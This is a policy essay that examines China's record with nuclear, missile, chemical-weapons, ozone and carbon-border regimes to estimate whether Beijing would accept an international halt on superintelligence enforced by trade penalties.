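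Beijing had warned Moscow beforehand not to accept obligations on China's behalf. Its public answer came within a week, on 31 July, when it called instead for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons and for a conference of heads of government to discuss this, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*. Peking Review (1963) printed the letter sent to other governments with the proposal. Like the test ban, the proposal was an equal rule on paper that would have fallen mainly on the other side. China had no nuclear weapons to give up, while the three countries that wrote the test ban would have had to destroy their whole arsenals.

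Peking Radio was blunter, calling the treaty an attempt "to bind China hand and foot", according to N.Z.P.A.-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*. The State Department answered that the Chinese had exposed themselves to the indignation of most of the world's people.

Most of the pressure China faced was disapproval of this kind. The treaty did not penalize countries for staying out, and they gained little except approval by joining. In October, delegates to the UN First Committee (1963), which deals with disarmament, were still appealing to countries that could build nuclear weapons to join. The People's Republic did not take part in those discussions because it had no seat at the United Nations until 1971.

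China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. In its statement on the test, the Chinese Government (1964) called the 1963 test ban treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world", meant to consolidate the monopoly of the three nuclear powers. It also claimed that the American nuclear threat had forced it to build the bomb. The treaty can hardly have caused the programme, which produced a bomb so soon afterwards.

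The episode is evidence against the idea that equal terms reduce resentment. The countries that wrote the rule also bound themselves by it, but Beijing was still furious, because the same terms left China without a weapon that they had. A halt would differ in an important way, because no country would have superintelligence when it began. But it would freeze the American lead, and a Chinese official who wanted to call that lead a monopoly could cite precedent going back sixty years.

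### Twenty-four years outside the NPT

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, most members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, but the five countries that had tested a device before 1967 may join without giving theirs up. Beijing denounced this treaty too, calling it a superpower monopoly. The complaint of discrimination had more substance than in 1963, because the NPT does divide countries into two classes. But China was in the favoured class, and could have joined in 1968 and kept all its warheads.

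China had the bomb in 1964 but joined the NPT only in 1992. That delay is a problem for the simplest version of the timing argument, which is that China accepts universal rules once they no longer keep it from getting the capability it wants.

Part of the explanation is that the treaty would also have restricted China's nuclear exports. Medeiros (2002), in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, studied two decades of negotiations between the United States and China. He found that in the early 1980s, Chinese companies were selling nuclear equipment and materials abroad without safeguards, and China was directly helping Pakistan's weapons programme. China's nuclear industry was poor and wanted the business, and the government had almost no bureaucracy to control it. Apart from the money, officials also rejected the treaty as illegitimate.

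At first, American diplomats relied mainly on inducements. They used China's desire for a nuclear trade agreement and closer relations with Washington to get it to adopt basic trade controls and join the International Atomic Energy Agency. After the Tiananmen killings of 1989, Beijing also wanted to repair its image, and by then it saw that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was gaining legitimacy and could help China's own security. It joined as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, a status that almost no other country could have. *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* counts the NPT among three major treaties that China signed in the 1990s after it had "lambasted" them for years. The other two dealt with chemical weapons and nuclear tests.

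The United States pressed China hardest after China had joined the NPT. The treaty contains little detail on how members should run their export controls, so Washington applied its own strict interpretation and pushed Beijing to limit nuclear trade with Algeria, Iran and Pakistan. It threatened sanctions and also raised the prospect of putting into effect a nuclear cooperation agreement that had been dormant since the 1980s. China issued its first comprehensive public rules on nuclear exports. In 1997 it agreed to end all nuclear trade with Iran, which the treaty did not require. Medeiros concluded that China had moved from outright opposition to defending the nuclear rules.

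This case is the most encouraging one here for advocates of common rules. The United States applied most of the pressure, in its own name, and the results lasted because China had come to accept the rule behind the demands. But China also got a place in a privileged class, and the middle-powers plan has no such class. The founding seat on the Executive Council that MIRI's proposal would give China comes closest, but it would not let China keep training large models.

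### Finishing the tests first

China kept testing nuclear weapons after Russia, France and the United States stopped in the early 1990s, although in December 1993 it joined the United Nations consensus in favour of negotiating a complete ban. Johnson (2013), in *Embedding the CTBT in norms law and practice*, writes that China "was not ready to stop" and carried out one or two tests a year while negotiators in Geneva drafted the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT).

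China did help negotiate the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). According to *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a report from Stanford University's CISAC, these were the first important multilateral disarmament treaty talks in which China took part from beginning to end, and the first in which it had great influence as a nuclear power.

The Chinese government announced a moratorium on nuclear testing in a statement dated 29 July 1996, which its ambassador sent to the United Nations for circulation (UN General Assembly, *Letter dated 29 July 1996 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 1996). According to Our China Story's *Chinese government suspended nuclear testing*, the government said that it was responding to the demands of many non-nuclear countries and that it had built a "streamlined and effective" nuclear force after more than thirty years of effort. Negotiations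 on the test-ban treaty ended on 22 August. The General Assembly approved the treaty on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, and China signed it on 24 September. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs still points out that only the United States, as the host country, signed before China.

So the government mentioned both what others wanted and the tests it had finished, and the two reasons are compatible. Suppose, in made-up units, that foreign disapproval does China 4 units of harm for as long as it refuses to sign. While completing the tests is worth 10, it refuses. Once the tests are over and the freedom to test again is worth only 2, it signs, even though the pressure hasn't increased. In this example, China signs because of the disapproval, but only after it has finished testing.

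*Chinese nuclear threat is real*, a 1999 opinion piece in The Japan Times, lists other explanations, including general pressure against proliferation and Japanese moves to suspend part of Japan's aid. It favors a third, that Chinese scientists expected a technical breakthrough that would let them manage without tests, but this was an outsider's assumption. France also held six final tests in 1995 and 1996 before signing, so China was not unusual in completing its tests first.

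China still gave something up by accepting the treaty. By its own count, it had conducted fewer tests than any of the other four recognised nuclear powers, and the treaty would stop it from catching up. Arnett, in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, calls China's acceptance of the treaty a watershed in its arms control policy. He adds that the ban had an important effect even on established arsenals, although by then missiles and other delivery systems mattered more to modernisation than new warheads.

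China's signing of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 is evidence that Beijing will not reject every limit that leaves a rival ahead. China could tolerate a modest permanent lag in warhead design because it could deter an attack with far fewer weapons than the United States had, and it could keep improving the missiles that carried them. It is much less clear whether Chinese leaders think a country can have "enough" AI in the same way, since AI is also a source of economic growth, where being second costs money every year.

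China's commitment to the treaty has limits. CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence think tank, notes that China's disarmament ambassador, Sha Zukang, listed several disappointments with the final text. China was the second country to sign. Thirty years later, neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, according to NTI's *Nuclear Testing*. All 44 countries named in an annex must ratify before it takes effect, so inspectors have no right to visit a suspected test site in either country. China has not ratified ahead of the United States, and it would probably want at least as much reciprocity in an agreement that required more of it.

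### Promises about missiles

The Missile Technology Control Regime is a group of supplier countries that restricts exports of missiles and the technology used to make them. The United States negotiated it with the other G7 countries between 1982 and 1987, without China. *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (Speier 1995) gives an American negotiator's account of the talks. In the late 1980s, Chinese companies began selling missiles in the Middle East, South Asia and North Africa.

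Washington then spent more than a decade trying to get Beijing to follow the club's rules from outside:

- In 1988 and 1989, after American complaints, China made a few narrow and ambiguous commitments.
- In 1991 the United States imposed sanctions over missile sales to Pakistan. It removed them after China promised to follow the regime's basic guidelines.
- In 1993 it imposed sanctions over Pakistan again, and again removed them in return for a Chinese pledge.
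- In 1997 China agreed to stop some exports of cruise missiles to Iran.
- In November 2000 it promised not to help other countries develop missiles that could carry nuclear weapons.
- In 2002 it published a control list for missile exports.
- In 2004 it applied to join the regime, and the members did not admit it.

Unlike today's chip controls, these sanctions came with a demand that China could meet, and Washington lifted them when Beijing made the promises it wanted. If pressure that ends when the target complies works better than containment, it should have worked here.

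American pressure worked up to a point. Medeiros thinks the changes in Chinese policy were modest but would probably not have happened without the United States, because almost nobody else was pushing for them. By the early 2000s, Chinese missile exports had shrunk from complete missiles for many customers to parts and technology with civilian uses for a few. These exports still made a substantial difference to the programmes of Pakistan and Iran. Chinese officials had interpreted their pledges narrowly so that sales could continue.

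The American demands also caused lasting resentment. Medeiros describes a "deep sense of mutual distrust and recrimination" over missiles that did not affect the nuclear talks to the same degree. Few Chinese policymakers accepted that the club's guidelines were an international norm, or that missiles were uniquely dangerous weapons. They asked why the United States could sell arms to Taiwan while China could not sell missiles to Pakistan, and the Americans refused to treat the two as the same issue. Because every pledge came from bargaining with Washington, many in Beijing saw them as favours they could withdraw if relations soured. When the United States pursued missile defences that seemed to threaten China's own deterrent, Beijing went back on some of its pledges.

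A halt coalition led by Washington could have the same problem. China might keep its AI limits while relations are good and loosen them after a US arms sale to Taiwan. Middle powers would have fewer disputes with China that Beijing could link to AI limits, although the Netherlands and Japan would certainly have some.

A pledge could end a sanction, but it did not guarantee China membership. For thirteen years after the first sanctions, China followed, or half followed, the rules of a group it did not belong to. When it finally applied to join, it was refused. That refusal matters mainly for whether Beijing would believe a new offer of membership.

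### Clubs inside and outside the UN

Another supplier club, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, did admit China that same year, 2004. The group's members agree on the conditions for exporting nuclear equipment and materials. China already belonged to the NPT and had its own nuclear export rules, so it had to change little to join, and it gained a say in the group's guidelines and control lists.

But China did not join the Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched in 2003. Participants agree to stop and search shipments they suspect of carrying weapons of mass destruction or parts for them. China questioned whether intercepting ships in this way was legal. Joining would also have given it a share of the policing but no new market or technology. China would very likely raise the same legal objection to a coalition that stopped ships to look for smuggled AI chips.

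| | Pressure, and who applied it | What joining offered | What China did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Condemnation by the authors and appeals at the UN | Approval | Denounced it and tested in 1964 |
| NPT, 1968–1992 | American inducements and persuasion | Recognised nuclear-weapon status | Denounced it, then joined |
| CTBT, 1994–1996 | Widespread disapproval; Japanese moves to suspend some aid | A share in the drafting and a better image | Finished its tests and signed, but has not ratified |
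| Missile regime, 1991–2004 | American sanctions | An end to sanctions; membership sought only in 2004 | Made promises, kept some, and failed to get in |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2004 | No penalty for staying out | A say in the rules | Joined |
| Proliferation Security Initiative, since 2003 | An American invitation | A share in enforcement | Stayed out |

China's State Council Information Office gave the latest official account of China's position in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper published that November. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, notes that the government had not published one on the subject since 2005. In the white paper, officials describe China as an active participant in the Nuclear Suppliers Group and say the group should aim to strengthen the NPT. They say only that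 China "maintains contacts" with the missile regime and with similar clubs for chemical and biological goods and for conventional arms. They ask those clubs to stay technical and keep out of normal trade.

China may simply prefer the club that admitted it. A more charitable explanation is that China trusts a supplier club more if it serves a treaty that nearly every country has joined. The Nuclear Suppliers Group admitted China and serves such a treaty, while the missile regime does neither, so comparing the two cannot show which feature matters to China. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, which would begin as a club of exporters and admit China later, would also lack both features at first.

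China has also tried to turn its complaint into international policy. In October 2021 it submitted a draft resolution on peaceful uses of technology to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. The text emphasises every state's right to the fullest possible exchange of technology for peaceful purposes, and calls for an end to undue restrictions on developing countries. The Assembly adopted it again in two later sessions, by what the white paper calls an overwhelming majority. A halt coalition that blocked chip exports would have to explain to many of the governments that voted for the resolution why its restrictions were justified.

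The Federation of American Scientists' *New Chinese White Paper Subtly Criticizes Trump's Approach to Arms Control* shows that Chinese officials were already making such complaints in a 2019 paper, where they accused unnamed countries of "pragmatism and double standards" over proliferation. In the 2025 paper, officials extend the argument to outer space, cyberspace and AI. They write that rules made by "certain country blocs" cannot replace universally accepted norms and cannot be "an excuse for sanctioning and suppressing other nations". That is very close to how Beijing would see the middle-powers plan, although the officials were not writing about a halt agreement.

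China voted several times for Security Council sanctions on North Korea over its nuclear and missile tests, before joining Russia in 2022 to veto a further round. In the white paper, officials say that China strictly carries out the Council's nonproliferation resolutions, and they condemn the abuse of "unilateral sanctions under the pretext of international security". So Beijing cares about who decides on sanctions, but does not object in principle to penalising a country that builds dangerous weapons.

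China has a veto in the Security Council, so a halt coalition could not impose the penalties Beijing considers most legitimate on China without its consent. If China joined an agreement early, the Council could press other countries to follow, and China's record suggests it might well go along. If China stayed out, the coalition would have to act without the Council, and Beijing would treat its sanctions as unilateral no matter how many governments had signed the agreement.

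### Bargaining and reputation

Scholars disagree about why China changed. Medeiros argues in *Reluctant Restraint* (2007) that American diplomacy played a significant and enduring role in getting China to recognise the dangers of proliferation and change its behaviour. Johnston's *Social States* looks instead at how working inside international institutions changes a country's representatives, and why states sometimes cooperate against their material interest.

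Medeiros finds that American pressure succeeded mostly by speeding up changes that had already begun in China, rather than by forcing changes that China resisted. The forced changes mainly concerned missiles and promises that went beyond what the treaties required, and they were hard to sustain. Among the conditions inside China, he ranks acceptance of the rule itself as the most important, followed by what Beijing wanted from other countries at the time, and then by whether its bureaucracy could do what its leaders had promised.

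Medeiros's comparison is evidence that pressure works better when both sides share the reason for it. The United States pressed China on nuclear and missile exports during the same years, and it had more success on nuclear exports, where Chinese officials had come to believe in the rule. But the comparison doesn't support the idea that announcing a reason is enough, because those officials took about two decades to come to that belief. Industry incentives and the quarrel over Taiwan also made the missile case harder.

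Johnston wanted to explain why a rising power with a hard-headed view of security would accept limits that did not increase its relative power. He conducted more than 120 interviews with Chinese officials and others who had dealt with them. *Social States* (Ambrosetti 2010), a French review of Johnston's book of the same title, sets out his three processes: imitation, sensitivity to approval, and persuasion.

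After China joined the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in 1980, its Foreign Ministry began by copying the working habits of other delegations and built up its own group of arms control experts. These experts' careers depended on taking part in the talks, and as the talks grew more frequent and more technical, they gained influence over the army and the nuclear weapons establishment.

Johnston thinks China accepted the test ban because it cared about other countries' approval. The ban went against the interests of the army, which wanted to complete its nuclear programme. Diplomats looked for compromises that would spare China international disgrace and protect its image as a responsible major power. They worried most after non-Western countries condemned the Chinese tests of 1993 to 1996. The government's statement of July 1996, which mentioned many non-nuclear countries, fits this explanation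 well. China seems to have minded disapproval from developing countries more than disapproval from the United States, which it was used to.

Johnston also discusses two cases in which pressure failed. China ignored foreign criticism of its human rights record, and it refused to sign the 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines. Ambrosetti thinks the landmine case shows how weak a campaign can be when it bypasses the forums that most governments accept and relies on public pressure from campaign groups. Smaller countries led the Ottawa negotiations, and the United States did not sign either. The middle-powers plan for AI would begin in much the same way, but it would add trade penalties, which the Ottawa Convention did not have. Its supporters must hope that these penalties would persuade countries to join when disapproval could not.

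Both reviewers question Johnston's evidence. Olson (2012), in *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, points out that the interviews were anonymous and took place between 1996 and 2001, so Chinese thinking may have changed since. Olson adds that it is hard to prove socialisation caused a change in policy. Ambrosetti objects to Johnston's sharp distinction between reputation and material power. A government with a bad reputation may lose trade or allies, and international disapproval may exist partly because a strong country has pressured weaker ones to express it.

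The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because they draw on different cases. Medeiros found bargaining when he studied exports, where Washington had specific demands and could offer or withhold specific things. Johnston chose multilateral talks where there was little evidence of bribes or threats, and found that reputation mattered. Both agree that a Chinese community of arms control experts grew, and Medeiros, despite his interest in American policy, gives international forums the most credit for creating it.

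### How far the record carries over to AI

American bargaining succeeded when China badly wanted something from the United States, in the early 1980s and again after Tiananmen. Medeiros warned in 2002 that sanctions by then did China little harm and would probably work less well in future. Chips still give the United States some leverage because Chinese companies want American ones, but Beijing has limited that leverage by keeping many of them out.

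The demands were also much smaller. Washington never made China give up its own missiles during the missile dispute, and the NPT let it keep its bombs. In the white paper, officials still defend developing missiles for self-defence. China has twice faced a rule that would have limited its own most important weapons programme. It rejected the first in 1963, when it had no bomb, and signed the second in 1996, when it had what it considered an effective force. These are only two cases, and China changed enormously between them, but neither gives any reason to expect Beijing to accept a limit partway through building a capability.

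The timing argument poses a problem for a halt on superintelligence. A country can agree to a nuclear test ban after finishing its tests, but a ban on building superintelligence would not help if the country had already built it. More hopefully, Chinese leaders may regard good existing AI as the equivalent of their 1996 arsenal, enough to keep China safe and prosperous, and may accept a ban on going further. The halt would then have to begin when they thought their own models were good enough, and let them keep using those models.

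Concern for reputation may carry over to AI even less easily. In 1996 China was one of the last countries still testing nuclear weapons, and governments around the world wanted it to stop. No comparable norm exists against trying to build superintelligence, and the American companies that lead the field are doing it openly. Time is another problem, because China took sixteen years after joining the Conference on Disarmament to sign the test ban. The AI dialogue that Trump and Xi scheduled for November 2026 may eventually produce Chinese officials with a stake in common limits, but people who fear that superintelligence will arrive soon do not think there is that much time.

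China's record on verification is mixed. It reports that it received 701 inspections under the chemical weapons treaty by the end of 2024. It is far more guarded about its nuclear forces. Officials argue in the white paper that openness should be voluntary and that stating one's intentions is the most practical kind. They also want the countries with the largest arsenals to make deep cuts before the others join. If Beijing treated AI like nuclear weapons, it would expect American companies to cut back first and would resist foreign inspectors in its data centres until they had.

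The record also gives reason to doubt McGuire's expectation that China will accept limits once it has fallen eighteen months or two years behind. In 1963 China was much further behind than that, and it called the test ban treaty a fraud and built the bomb. When it signed a test ban treaty in 1996, its arsenal was weaker than America's, but it trusted that arsenal. McGuire could fairly reply that the 1963 treaty carried no penalty and that China could build the bomb without buying American machines.

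## Treaties that restrict trade with non-members

Unlike any of the nuclear and missile regimes, two treaties combine the main features of a halt coalition: a limit on every member, a trade penalty for countries outside, and membership open to any country that accepts the limit. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans a whole class of weapons. The European Union's carbon border charge, which took full effect on 1 January 2026, works in a similar way, though it isn't a treaty. The Montreal Protocol is the most useful case because China refused its original terms and then joined on better ones.

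### How China came to join the ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields life on earth from ultraviolet radiation. Governments did little until the mid-1980s, when British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The countries that signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 agreed to freeze their production of the main CFCs and then halve it.

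They also agreed to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. The 1987 wording of the trade clause, *Article 4*, from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), which looks after the treaty, required members to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty's entry into force. That ban began on 1 January 1990. Members also had to list products containing the chemicals, and would then stop importing those products from non-members.

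A country could escape the penalty without joining. The treaty's present wording, published as UNEP's *Article 4*, says members may allow the trade if they find that a non-member keeps all the limits and reports its data. The list accompanying UNEP's *Decision IV/17C* includes a later decision on applying this exemption to Colombia. A halt coalition could adopt a similar exemption. China could then end the penalties by keeping the limits and proving it, without signing a text that others had written.

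China and India refused to sign the Montreal Protocol in 1987. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) compares their reasons. Both governments thought rich countries should pay to fix the problem, since those countries had less than a quarter of the world's population but consumed 88% of its CFCs. The treaty already gave developing countries ten extra years to meet its limits, but China and India didn't think this was enough. A Chinese environmental official said that his country would suffer most if the ozone layer broke down, since it had a fifth of the world's people, but that it would go on making the chemicals anyway because the pull of modernisation was so strong. By 1989 China had twelve CFC factories.

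The two countries had a strong bargaining position because, although they used only a small fraction of the world's ozone-depleting chemicals, their demand was growing fast. Even if China, India, Indonesia and Brazil had kept to the treaty's schedule, with its ten-year delay, their expected growth would have doubled CFC production from its 1986 level. At a conference in London in 1989, China's environment commissioner proposed a global fund, paid for entirely by industrialised countries, to help China give up the chemicals.

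Members met in London again in June 1990 and agreed to most of this. They also made their own limits much stricter, replacing the plan to halve CFC production with a complete phase-out by 2000. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records that Margaret Thatcher offered at least $9 million to the new Multilateral Fund, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined the treaty. India's delegate said the original text had discriminated against developing countries, but the new one met many of her concerns. China's delegate said he would recommend ratification.

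Pfluger writes that China signed that same month, but this seems to be a mistake. According to Hansard (1991), the official record of the British Parliament, treaty members were still welcoming an announcement a year later that China would accede. At that meeting, they also raised the interim fund to $200 million. China joined in 1991.

### The penalty, the money and the extra time

Comparing the terms that China refused with the terms it accepted helps to separate the possible causes.

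| | 1987 terms | 1990 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Imports from non-members | Banned from 1990 | Banned from 1990, with more chemicals added later |
| Exports to non-members | Banned from 1993, but only for developing-country members | Banned from 1993 for all members |
| Extra time for developing countries | Ten years | Ten years |
| Main CFC limit for rich countries | Half of earlier production | Zero by 2000 |
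| Money | A general promise of help | A fund to cover the agreed extra costs of complying |
| Technology | Exchange of research and information | Transfer of the best substitutes on favourable terms |
| If the help falls short | No special protection | A developing country can report this, and members suspend non-compliance procedures while they decide what to do |

The extra ten years can't explain why China changed its mind, because it had already turned them down. The threat of a trade ban hadn't persuaded it in 1987 either. The limits became stricter in 1990, which should have made joining less attractive. The biggest improvements were in money, technology and protection against broken promises. Developing countries also gained real control over the fund. They held half the seats on its executive committee, and decisions made without consensus needed a majority among developing countries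 as well as among rich ones.

But the penalty had grown as well. The import ban had been in force for six months when the London meeting opened. By then the treaty's members, about 60 of them, accounted for more than 90% of the production and consumption of the chemicals, so a country outside had few places left to trade. The export ban was still to come, and it would now apply to rich members too. We therefore can't tell from the timing whether the money would have been enough without the ban.

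A made-up example shows why a treaty might need both a trade ban and a fund. Suppose that giving up CFCs would cost China 8 units, and that the trade ban would cost it 5 if it stayed out. China would stay out, because joining would cost more. If a fund then paid 6 of the 8, joining would cost only 2, and China would sign. But without the trade ban, staying out would cost nothing, so China would still have a reason to refuse the fund's offer. A fund that covered the full cost would remove this problem, but members would pay more.

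Differences between Chinese industries support this account. Refrigerator makers earned a lot from exports, and Pfluger reports that China hoped the treaty's technical help would keep such firms competitive and let them trade with members. Foam makers sold mainly at home, so foreign trade bans hardly threatened them, and they switched because of the fund's money. However, this evidence is partly about how firms complied after China joined rather than why the government signed.

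Pfluger concludes that China and India ratified mainly because of side payments, the money and technology that members offered in return for joining, with the threat of trade sanctions in support. He bases this ranking on earlier case studies and doesn't measure the effects separately. *The road ahead*, an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, also calls the fund pivotal in getting developing countries to ratify and names China as its largest recipient. The treaty is therefore good evidence that a penalty can form part of a successful offer, but poor evidence that countries join mainly because of the penalty.

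Beijing had other reasons to join. Its environmental agency was weak and short of staff and money, and stood to gain authority by running the fund's projects. Chinese scientists had been pressing politicians to take ozone depletion seriously since at least 1986. China also won prestige by leading the negotiations over the new terms, and in 1991 it joined the agreement it had helped to rewrite.

According to UNEP's report, developing countries' delegates at the London meeting complained mostly about money, access to technology and limits on their industries. One said his country had to turn investors away because of its CFC quota. The trade ban seems to have bothered them less than paying for damage that others had done. Any resentment China felt about the pressure in 1990 didn't last as it did over missile exports. In 1999 China hosted the meeting at which members adopted a further set of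 controls, now called the Beijing Amendment.

### A milder penalty for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997. Its members must destroy any chemical weapons they have, and they restrict trade in the ingredients. Rautenbach and Kumar, in *Chemical Weapons Convention*, explain that the rules for non-members depend on which of three lists, called schedules, a chemical is on:

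- Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin. Members may supply them only to other members.
- Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which textile firms use in dyeing. For the first three years, non-members could still buy these chemicals if they certified how they would use them. Since 29 April 2000 members have had to refuse all such trade with them.
- Schedule 3 includes phosgene, an ingredient of plastics. Non-members can still buy it if they certify the use and the users and promise not to pass it on.

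Rautenbach and Kumar, who work for the organisation that runs the convention, say that the trade measures have helped in "promoting universal adherence", but they cite no study and name no country that joined because of the measures. The convention now has 193 members, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside. We would expect membership this high if the measures had worked, but also if most governments had no chemical weapons and saw little reason to refuse. China was a member from the start, so the measures never put any pressure on it.

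The penalty is also small. Industry doesn't make large commercial quantities of Schedule 2 chemicals, and non-members can still buy the more widely used Schedule 3 chemicals. Egypt, Israel and North Korea have been under the Schedule 2 ban for more than 26 years. All three have serious disputes with their neighbours, and losing access to a few specialised chemicals has not outweighed whatever security reasons they have for staying out. A country that saw advanced AI as vital to its security would probably also stay out despite a penalty this small. The middle-powers plan proposes far heavier penalties, but these would also give a country more to resent.

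Joining the treaty formally brings a right to normal trade. Rautenbach and Kumar say members may not keep restrictions among themselves that would hinder trade in chemicals for peaceful purposes. Yet a separate group of chemical suppliers still exists, and China has contacts with it but is not a member. Chinese officials could fairly ask a halt coalition whether its members would keep similar groups after China had signed.

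### Europe's carbon border charge

The European Union makes its heavy industry buy allowances for the carbon dioxide it emits. Since January 2026, its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) has also charged importers for emissions from making certain goods abroad, including steel, cement, aluminium and fertiliser. Importers pay by buying certificates, which cost €82.32 each in the third quarter of 2026, according to SteelOrbis' *EU CBAM certificate price rises to €82.32 for Q3 2026* (2026). The price is based on what European firms pay for their own allowances.

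The charge resembles a universal rule in some respects. The EU justifies it by a global harm, applies it to many countries, and is phasing out a benefit to its own producers, who have received many of their allowances free. SteelOrbis' *European Commission* reports that the charge began gradually replacing those free allowances in 2026. But protecting European industry was part of its purpose from the beginning. *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026), written for the climate research group Sandbag, describes the charge as protection against competitors from countries with lower carbon costs. The European Commission has also proposed a temporary fund to reimburse some exposed European industries for part of their carbon costs.

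No country can join the scheme, but a foreign producer can reduce the charge by paying for carbon at home. Caixin's *中国碳市场获欧盟“碳关税”认可* (2026) reports that the Commission published detailed rules for this on 16 November 2026. They cover payments under China's national carbon market and those in India, South Korea and several other countries. SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* explains that only money a producer actually paid will count, not free allowances, and that an independent certifier must check the claim.

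On 1 January, as soon as the charge began, China's Commerce Ministry called the rules "unfair" and "discriminatory", according to Xinhua's *China stresses climate cooperation with EU, vows measures against unfair trade rules*. Its most specific complaint was about default values, the emissions figures that the EU uses when it lacks reliable data from a product's factory. The ministry said the EU had set these too high for Chinese goods and planned to raise them every year for three years. It also accused the EU of a double standard, because Brussels had just relaxed its own planned ban on new petrol and diesel cars. In the same statement, the ministry offered to keep working with Europe on climate change.

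The protest continued after the EU had recognised China's carbon market. On 1 December the ministry asked the public whether the charge broke treaties between China and the EU or discriminated against Chinese firms, and invited suggestions for remedies, Xinhua's *China seeks public opinion on EU carbon border mechanism's impact on trade* (2026) reports. The same day, European negotiators reached a provisional deal to strengthen the charge, according to the Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026). The Commission had proposed extending it to 180 products made with steel and aluminium, such as washing machines. Yicai Global's *China Seeks Public Feedback on Impact of EU Expansion* (2026) now puts the possible number at 417, starting in 2028. The ministry could therefore have been responding to the expansion rather than ignoring the concession.

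Global Times' *China seeks public feedback on EU's CBAM, proposed expansion* quotes Jian Junbo, who directs Fudan University's centre for relations with Europe. He accepts that the EU's carbon border charge was not specifically designed to target China, but still calls it a form of protectionism "under the banner of environmental protection". His view is awkward for supporters of common rules because it shows that a Chinese expert can accept that a rule is general and still think its stated purpose hides another one.

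Meanwhile China has been extending its own carbon market, which covered only power stations when it began in 2021. In March 2025 the government added steel, cement and aluminium smelting, all of which the European charge covers. The market now includes 3,680 large emitters, which produce more than 65% of the country's carbon dioxide, according to Xinhua's *China's carbon market expands as annual trading volume hits record high* (2026). The next step, which adds chemicals and petrochemicals, would raise that share to about 80%, according to China Economic Review's *China to add chemicals, petrochemicals to carbon emissions offsetting scheme* (2026). 최, in *중 탄소배출권 거래량 10억t 돌파, 2027년 유화분야로 확대*, adds that officials plan to make firms pay for a growing share of their allowances. The price closed at 98.11 yuan a tonne on 20 October, more than double its level when the market opened.

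Not all of this is due to Europe. China has promised that its emissions will peak before 2030, and it ran local carbon markets for years before the national one. It is also adding oil refining, methanol and ethylene to the national market, though the European charge doesn't cover them. The pressure may have sped up a policy that China wanted anyway, as Medeiros found with nuclear exports.

### Protesting and adjusting together

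Arithmetic shows why Beijing might do both. At recent exchange rates, China's carbon price of 98 yuan a tonne is about €12. Suppose the European charge applied in full, at €82 a tonne, and a Chinese steelmaker received nine-tenths of its allowances free. It would pay about €1 a tonne in China and €81 to the EU. If it had to buy all its allowances, it would pay €12 in China and €70 to the EU. Its total would be the same, but €11 more would stay in China. The government can collect that money while also campaigning to reduce the European charge.

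This incentive is limited because most Chinese steel never goes to Europe. Making a mill pay for its allowances raises the cost of everything it produces, including steel for Chinese buildings. The border charge alone would be a weak reason for Beijing to raise its carbon price, which is still less than a sixth of Europe's, to the European level.

The protests and the adjustments also come from different people. The Commerce Ministry speaks for exporters, while the environment ministry runs the carbon market. Companies have to deal with their customers whatever either ministry says. Wu (2026), in *‘It’s absurd’*, describes a small exporter of metal hardware in Hebei whose German client sent him a spreadsheet to fill in with the carbon intensity of his materials, which his firm could not track. Without the completed form, the goods would not clear customs. Many producers called the system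 red tape, but they were weighing the cost of complying against losing the market. People's Daily Online's *Aluminum feels the heat of EU carbon tariff* reports that many companies saw payments in China's carbon market as a practical way to cut their European bills. In early 2026, aluminium firms couldn't do this because trading for their sector had not begun.

Research institutes have combined the two responses in a single document. In September, the Yicai Research Institute's *企业绿色转型进行时* (2026) complained that high default values and the EU's failure to recognise Chinese carbon prices made exporters pay twice. It then recommended that China build an emissions measurement system that foreigners would trust.

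Of the four forms of backlash, the carbon charge has produced hostile statements and may yet produce retaliation, depending on what the ministry does after its consultation. It hasn't visibly hardened China's climate policy. With chips, Beijing turned away American products that it could have bought. One likely reason for the difference is that a Chinese steelmaker can lower the carbon charge by changing its conduct, while no Chinese AI company can loosen the chip controls that way. Another is that carbon pricing already suited the Chinese government, whereas a limit on AI might not. We can't tell from the carbon case which reason matters more.

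Chinese officials call both measures discriminatory, but they mostly accuse Europe of protectionism rather than containment. Perhaps a trading partner trying to protect its steel mills seems less threatening to them than a military rival trying to stay ahead. A halt coalition might hope for the milder accusation, especially if the United States did not lead it.

### CFCs were easier to give up than AI

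Ordinary people lost very little when CFCs were phased out. Du Pont and other manufacturers first complained that alternatives would be costly and unrealistic, then developed them fairly quickly. As Pfluger notes, consumers didn't care what coolant their refrigerator used as long as it worked. A halt would also leave people with useful technology, and narrow AI might provide some of what they want from superintelligence, such as new medicines. But a halt agreement would offer no substitute to a government that wanted superintelligence to get ahead of its rivals.

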